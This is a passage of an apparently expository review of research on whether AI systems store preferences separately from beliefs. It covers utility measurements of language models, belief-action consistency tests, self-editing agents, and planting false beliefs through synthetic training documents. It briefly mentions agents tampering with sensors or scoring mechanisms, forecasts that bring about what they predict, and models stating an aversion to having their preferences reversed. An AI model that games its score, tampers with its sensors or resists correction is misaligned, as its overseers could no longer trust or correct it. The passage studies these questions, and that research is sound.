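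The user supplies a goal as a picture, for example of a cup in the robot's gripper. The system predicts the results of different series of actions and chooses one that should bring the scene close to the picture. It acts, looks again and replans. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports tests on robot arms in two laboratories. Averaged across both, the arms reached a target position in 100% of trials, grasped a cup in 65% and a box in 25%, and moved either object while holding it in 75%. When guided by a series of pictures to pick up an object and place it elsewhere, they succeeded in 80% of trials with the cup and 65% with the box.

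Here an engineer can change the goal without retraining, by supplying another picture. The beliefs also come from training that did not depend on the robot's later tasks. However, the preferences are not fully independent of the model, because how close a scene is to the picture depends on the internal descriptions the system has learned. If it describes two cups alike, it cannot prefer one to the other, and retraining the part that produces the descriptions could change which scenes the system treats as closest to the same picture.

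*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes, however, that recent work on video generation and on models that both predict and act has blurred the line between predicting the world and choosing what to do.

### LeCun's fixed cost module

Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a complete architecture that separates preferences from beliefs in 2022. A perception module estimates the state of the world, a world model predicts what would follow from possible actions, and a cost module scores the predictions. An actor then looks for the actions with the lowest cost. The designer fixes part of the cost module, the *intrinsic cost*, and learning cannot change it. It might penalise damage to the robot or a low battery. Because the world model is separate, the agent can learn about the world without changing these penalties.

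The rest of the cost module is less separate from the agent's beliefs. A trainable *critic* estimates how much intrinsic cost will follow later, so that the agent doesn't have to plan indefinitely. These estimates are cached, so they would at first be out of date if the designer changed a penalty. Another module, the *configurator*, adjusts the weights of the penalties to suit the task, so the agent's trade-offs between them can change even though each penalty stays fixed.

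If a fixed cost depends on descriptions that the agent has learned, further learning may change what the cost penalises, as could happen with V-JEPA 2's pictures. If it depends on raw sensor readings instead, the agent may be able to reduce it by tampering with the sensors. Fixing the cost also prevents the agent from learning better penalties if the designer has chosen the wrong ones.

### A predictor without goals

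Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed removing preferences altogether. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes Scientist AI, a system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. It could help with research and act as a guardrail by estimating whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm.

One objection is that a predictor easily becomes part of an agent. If a user asks the predictor which of a thousand plans would yield the most fruit, and a robot carries out that plan, the combined system pursues fruit. Its preferences and beliefs are still separate, since the user supplies the goal, but it can be as dangerous as an ordinary agent with that goal.

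Predictions can also influence what they predict. Suppose a system forecasts whether a town's shops will run out of flour. If it announces a 99% chance of a shortage, people rush to buy flour and a shortage follows 99% of the time. If it announces a 20% chance, people stay calm and the chance is 20%. Both forecasts are accurate, but the first leaves less uncertainty and so earns a better average score under the usual rules for grading forecasts. Training on the outcomes of announced forecasts could therefore favour a system that causes shortages, as though it had a preference for them. Designers can remove this incentive by training only on events that the system's forecasts could not have affected.

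Richens and colleagues raise a further difficulty for safety proposals like this one. The guardrail needs a good model of the world the other AI acts in, but that AI may have learned things that nobody else has managed to model. Their theorem suggests a way to extract the missing model from the more capable AI itself, though so far they have demonstrated this only in an environment with 20 states. Even with a perfect model, someone would still have to decide what counts as harm and how much risk to accept. If the guardrail blocks every action with more than a 1% chance of serious harm, that threshold is a preference, and the people who set it can revise it without changing the model's predictions.

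## Measurements of language models and self-editing systems

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text and then, usually, to act as an assistant. Because it answers in words, researchers can ask it directly what it believes and prefers, which they cannot do with a rat or a Sokoban player. They can also repeat a question in many fresh conversations, where the model has no memory of its earlier answers. Nobody built a utility function or a table of probabilities into these models, so they give some evidence about whether training by itself produces separate preferences and beliefs.

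### How to test for separation

Suppose an orchard owner asks a language model which field to visit. A researcher could test the model in four steps:

1. Ask it, in one set of conversations, how likely the northern trees are to be bearing fruit.
2. Have it choose, in other conversations, between baskets and gambles with stated odds, and work out its utilities from the choices.
3. Use both sets of numbers to predict which field it will recommend when nobody states the odds.
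4. Change either the evidence or the value of a basket, then measure both sets again.

If the model gives the trees a 0.3 chance and values the baskets at 10, 4 and 0, it should recommend the south. If the owner then explains that half baskets are worth only 2, the model should switch to the north, which still scores 3, and keep its probability at 0.3. If the probability also rises, the model's preferences are biasing its beliefs. A report of animal tracks should raise the probability and leave the baskets' values unchanged.

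A wrong prediction in the third step can have several causes. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) divides a model's choices into beliefs, utilities and sensitivity, which is how reliably the model picks the option with the highest expected utility. A model with low sensitivity could have clear beliefs and preferences but still often choose against them. The paper adds that rival theories of choice would divide the same data differently.

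The first step also works only if the probability the model states is the one it acts on.

### Fitting utilities to choices

The best-known measurement of preferences comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models. They showed each model two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and asked it to reply with only the letter of the one it would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders and counted how often the model chose each outcome. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they tested only some of them, focusing on outcomes that seemed close in value or had appeared in few comparisons.

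They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen to fit the counts. In this *Thurstonian* model, the probability of choosing x over y is

Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. For example, if a horse has an average utility of 1, a kayak has 0.4 and both variances are 0.18, the formula gives Φ(0.6 / 0.6), so the model should choose the horse about 84% of the time.

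More capable models fitted this description better. Mazeika and colleagues measured capability by scores on MMLU, an exam-style test covering many subjects. As scores rose, models expressed firmer preferences, and the fitted utilities predicted more of the choices held back from the fitting. The chance that a sampled set of three outcomes contained a preference cycle fell below 1% in the largest models.

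They also compared the utility of a gamble with the average utility of its possible results. If $100 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of −1, an even chance of each should have a utility of 0. The gap between the gamble's utility and the average shrank as models became more capable. This test is stricter than it may appear because the fitting does not force the two to agree. It sets the scale of the utilities by how consistently a model chooses one outcome over another, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern set theirs using gambles.

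Gambles with stated odds don't require the model to supply any beliefs, so the researchers also used events whose probabilities it had to infer. For instance, a model's utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of its utilities for particular candidates winning. The gap between the two was again smaller in more capable models, and its size had a correlation of about −0.68 with MMLU score.

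Mazeika and colleagues also tested for instrumental preferences, using 20 small scenarios in which each of two starting situations could lead to either of two endings, as working hard might or might not lead to a promotion. In larger models, the utilities of the starting situations were closer to the values calculated from the utilities of the endings and the chances of reaching them. The fit was much worse when the chances were unrealistic, such as when hard work made promotion less likely. They took this as evidence that the models value some situations as means. But a cached value would also fit realistic chances if the model had learned from its training text that hard work is good. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by convincing the model that hard work harms its prospects at one firm and checking whether it immediately stops preferring hard work there.

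### How much depends on the question

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether superficial changes altered the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long software engineering logs. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly.

Critics have found more instability. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models' judgments shifted with the order of the options, how the question was asked and the surface form of the text. Averaging over both orders can hide the effect of order. If a model chooses a kayak 90% of the time when the kayak comes first and 30% when it comes second, the average is 60%, which looks like a mild preference for kayaks. But that average is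 only 10 points above indifference, while the order shifts the figure 30 points in either direction.

The same paper proposes that a language model may have several rankings and draw on different ones at different times. Suppose it ranks three outcomes in the order A, B, C 70% of the time and C, B, A the rest of the time. It then prefers A to B 70% of the time, and the figure is the same for B over C and A over C. A Thurstonian model with equal variances that fitted the first two figures would predict about 85% for the third. Its single utility function would treat the switching between two consistent rankings as noise.

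Models' answers can also be inconsistent when researchers change the type of question instead of its wording. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether one set of money values can explain both a model's valuations of single items and its choices between offers. For example, a model that values a bicycle at $300 and a kayak at $200 should prefer the bicycle for $250, a gain of $50, to the kayak for $180, a gain of $20. As the title indicates, the judgments were inconsistent.

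Newer models still give orderly answers within one type of question. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting on seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, with outcomes about religion, animals, countries and policy. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-back choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and subject. The paper's main claim is that such preferences may not act as incentives when the model has a task to do. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-utility option in just over 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. So a utility function can summarise a model's answers to one questionnaire much better than it summarises the model's other behaviour.

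### Do models act on the probabilities they state?

Beliefs raise a similar problem. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied it in medical diagnosis, using GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout. The models saw 200 cases for each of four conditions, and each case was repeated five times. In one conversation a model stated the probability that the patient had the condition, and in another it chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision.

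If the stated probability reflects all the model's information about a patient, its decision should add nothing to a prediction of whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model gives a hundred patients the same 0.4 chance of heart disease but diagnoses only half of them. If the diagnosed patients turn out to be ill more often than the others, the decisions reflect information that the stated probabilities left out. The decisions added some information in all 16 combinations of model and condition. On average, adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by about 5% for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 at its high setting, 6% for GPT-5 at its minimal setting and 15% for Llama.

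The models' choices still tracked their stated probabilities. In nine combinations, choices moved steadily toward the actions suited to illness as the stated probability rose. In six more, the data were consistent with a weaker version of this pattern, and only Llama's decisions about fever clearly violated it. The probabilities also stayed fairly stable when the researchers announced a rule for scoring them. Except in Llama, the announcement changed them about as much as asking again did.

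A model can pass these tests even if its beliefs violate the laws of probability. If 40% of patients are over 60, and a condition affects half of that group and a tenth of the other patients, its overall probability must be 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26. The models' answers typically deviated from this rule much more than a simple statistical predictor's did, including those of models that had done well on the other tests.

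### Changing one and watching the other

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) includes the fourth step of the test and uses the same models and conditions. The researchers described a model's preferences by three penalties, one each for a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferred decision.

Suppose the penalty is 1 for wrongly diagnosing the illness, 4 for wrongly ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, and the model gives a patient a 0.3 probability of being ill. The expected penalty is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for diagnosing the illness, 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so the model should defer. If the probability rises to 0.6, the expected penalty for diagnosis falls to 0.4 and diagnosis becomes the best choice. Diagnosis is also best if the probability stays at 0.3 but the penalty for deferring rises to 0.8. Changing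 either the belief or the preference therefore has a predictable effect on the decision.

The researchers estimated each model's costs from its decisions and stated probabilities. These estimates accounted for 61% to 82% of the decisions, depending on the model. The costs that the models reported when asked accounted for only 24% to 60%. An inspection that relied on a model's reported preferences would therefore often have been misleading.

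Next, they told the models either which costs to use or the true probability of illness, and measured how much the decisions improved. They compared the improvement with two predictions. One assumed that the prompt changed only what it targeted, either the costs or the probability the model used. The other used the costs that best fitted the decisions after the prompt. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions tracked the actual improvements perfectly.

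| What the prompt supplied | Correlation if only that part changes | Correlation using costs fitted afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The costs to use | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| The true probability | −0.26 | 0.75 |

The models responded to new costs roughly as expected if their beliefs and preferences were separate, although they often adopted the costs only partly. With new probabilities, the prediction failed unless the costs were allowed to change too. The right-hand column is weaker evidence than it looks because it uses costs estimated from the same decisions whose effects it predicts. The left-hand column is a fairer test, and it shows a sharp difference between the two kinds of prompt.

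Yamin and colleagues conclude that supplying a probability also changes a model's effective preferences, making it more averse to deferring. But much the same shift occurred when they gave a model a probability it had itself stated in another conversation, which added no new evidence about the patient. A possible explanation is that a model often defers out of habit when the prompt contains no number, and calculates when given one. Without a probability, the models deferred almost every time in some conditions, whereas with one, the fitted preferences accounted for 85% to 100% of decisions.

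On this explanation, the experiment shows that the models had no single set of costs that governed their choices in both situations, not that evidence changed their fundamental preferences. Preferences seemed to have little influence on beliefs. When the researchers specified costs before asking for probabilities, the rest of their analysis gave similar results.

### Wishful thinking in models

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, looked for wishful thinking by asking 16 models about 60 invented scenarios, such as a student taking an exam. Each model stated the probability of success and, separately, the probability of failure. The researchers measured optimism as

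P(success) − [100 − P(failure)]

with both probabilities in percentage points. The score was positive for 14 models, from 4.2 to 16.6 points, and negative for Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7). It was zero when the scenario stated the probability.

However, this score does not distinguish optimism from pessimism. It equals P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so a model scores 10 whether it answers 60 for success and 50 for failure or the reverse. If the true chance of success is 50, a model that answers 70 for success and 30 for failure is too optimistic but scores 0. The results do show that most of the models gave the two outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100.

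The study also compared models before and after assistant training. That training lowered the score in all five pairs of Qwen models, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and raised it in all four pairs of Llama models, by 15.2 to 40.9 points, though some of the models without assistant training often failed to answer in the required format. Training used to shape a model's conduct therefore also changes the probabilities it states. An engineer who retrains a model to alter its preferences can't assume that its beliefs will stay the same.

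A better test for wishful thinking would copy Mayraz's experiment by giving some copies of a model a reason to want high wheat prices and others a reason to want low ones. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) comes closer to this. It repeated four studies of political motivated reasoning on ten models from five families. In motivated reasoning, people weigh evidence to reach a conclusion they favour. The models did not reproduce the human pattern when they were not instructed to play a particular person.

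Such instructions, called personas, can affect reasoning. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) reported that a model answering as a physically disabled person scored 33% lower on average than the same model answering as an able-bodied one. But the persona had nothing to gain from a wrong answer, so this looks like stereotyping rather than wishful thinking.

Models do resist evidence for reasons other than preference. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) had models decide whether to convict after successive rounds of evidence. The models gave too little weight to weak evidence that contradicted stronger earlier evidence, even when told to use Bayes' rule. *DERELAB* (2026) found confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. In both studies, earlier beliefs distorted later ones, which breaks the rule of conditioning.

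The persuasion study also found that large models could imitate motivated updating when prompted to. This makes what a model says in a persona hard to interpret. A model that plays a hopeful farmer and predicts high prices may be accurately describing how such a farmer would think, while its own estimate stays the same.

### Planting a false belief

Researchers can also change a model's beliefs by training it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false claims, one at a time, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. One claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, they had another model write 40,000 documents that took it for granted, including news articles and textbook passages. They then trained the target model on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

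The planted beliefs affected answers well beyond the claims themselves. The cake belief could influence code for a smart oven, advice on safety in commercial kitchens and estimates of a bakery's maintenance budget. Most of the beliefs also persisted when the researchers told the model that it had recently learned something false, or had a second model argue against it over four turns. Putting the claim in the prompt also affected related answers, but the model often abandoned the claim when challenged. A method that edits particular facts inside the network did poorly throughout.

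Implausible claims were less stable. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. So a single belief may not guide everything the model does.

If a model's beliefs and preferences are separate, the cake belief should change only its instrumental preferences, such as which oven to buy, and not how it ranks a horse against a kayak. Slocum and colleagues measured how far factual beliefs spread, but not whether the model's values changed. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and report that this reduced its political bias and carried over to new scenarios, but they did not measure whether its factual beliefs changed. Testing whether a model stores beliefs and preferences separately would require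 measuring its probabilities and utilities before and after each kind of training.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models trained on documents to treat whatever is in a marked block of the prompt as true, so a user can change a belief by editing the block. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but in long arguments the beliefs gave way more easily than those of 25 comparison models, each of which learned one false fact from 10,000 documents.

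Both research groups also applied linear probes to their models' internal activity. Mazeika and colleagues could predict an outcome's utility this way, more accurately in larger models. Slocum and colleagues trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones, and these usually classified the planted claims as true. A stricter probe, trained on a smaller model to pick out planted falsehoods, still detected most of the claims, but none of those about events after the model's training data ended.

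These results suggest that a model's activity carries information about both truth and value. They don't show that the two are separate, since neither group compared its probes for one with probes for the other. A utility probe may be detecting a cached value that already includes beliefs about consequences. An intervention like the one in the Sokoban network would give stronger evidence. If changing the activity associated with truth altered a model's probabilities but not its utilities, and changing the activity associated with value did the reverse, an engineer could edit either the probabilities or the utilities alone.

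### What models prefer about their own future

Omohundro predicted that a system would want to keep its utility function. Mazeika and colleagues tested something similar by asking models to compare other outcomes with futures in which their own preferences had reversed, such as a model that preferred a horse to a kayak later preferring the kayak. More capable models were more averse to large reversals than to small ones. The researchers caution that this doesn't mean present models resist being changed, since the models only answered questions.

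Another of their results fits poorly with this apparent preference for stability. When choosing between $1,000 now and a larger sum after 1 to 60 months, GPT-4o discounted the future hyperbolically, steeply at first and then more slowly. More capable models fitted this pattern better. Such preferences can reverse as a reward gets closer, as the fruit-gathering machine's did, so a model could prefer that its values stay the same while having preferences that will change anyway.

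### Systems that edit themselves

Some systems can now change themselves instead of merely ranking possible changes. Schmidhuber's proposed Gödel machine would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system that tests changes to coding agents instead of requiring proof. The system keeps an archive of agents, chooses some as parents, and lets each parent edit its own code to produce a new agent. It adds promising new agents to the archive and discards the rest. The agents cannot edit the procedure that maintains the archive and chooses the parents.

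SEAL, from *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), changes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The model writes a *self-edit*, consisting of training data and settings for using them, and a fixed training procedure applies it. In one experiment, a small Llama model practised on 11 puzzles from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning, trying 15 self-edits on each. The researchers reinforced the self-edits that led to correct answers. On 8 new puzzles, 72.5% of the model's self-edits then produced a correct answer, compared with 20% before this practice. Without self-editing, the model solved none of the new puzzles. The researchers had chosen puzzles that the model could solve with suitable training, and the best such training still gave better results.

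SEAL is more directly relevant to separate storage, because a model's weights hold any beliefs and preferences it has. A self-edit that improves the model's answers could alter either. But the standard for a good self-edit, a correct answer to the puzzle, lies outside the weights. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) also restricts self-edits to supplying data and settings to a fixed training procedure.

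Later systems can rewrite more of themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a software problem, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure for whole lineages (an agent and its descendants). According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, and have improved performance in several domains. Being able to change how it searches for improvements doesn't give a system control over what counts as an improvement.

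In designs like the Darwin Gödel Machine and SEAL, the objective stays the same because people put it where the system cannot edit it. Suppose the orchard owner lets a hundred copies of the fruit-gathering machine rewrite themselves and keeps those that bring back the most fruit. If one copy rewrites itself to value empty baskets, he discards it. After many rounds, the remaining machines all gather fruit because he selected them for it, not because they chose to protect their goals. A system with access to its scoring mechanism may raise its score without doing the task any better.

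The archive of a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine could still provide evidence about separate storage, because the agents are readable code. Researchers could check whether later agents are more likely than earlier ones to keep their goals in one component and their information about the world in another. The result would bear on Omohundro's prediction only if the first agent lacked that division, since otherwise later agents might have inherited it from the programmers' original design.
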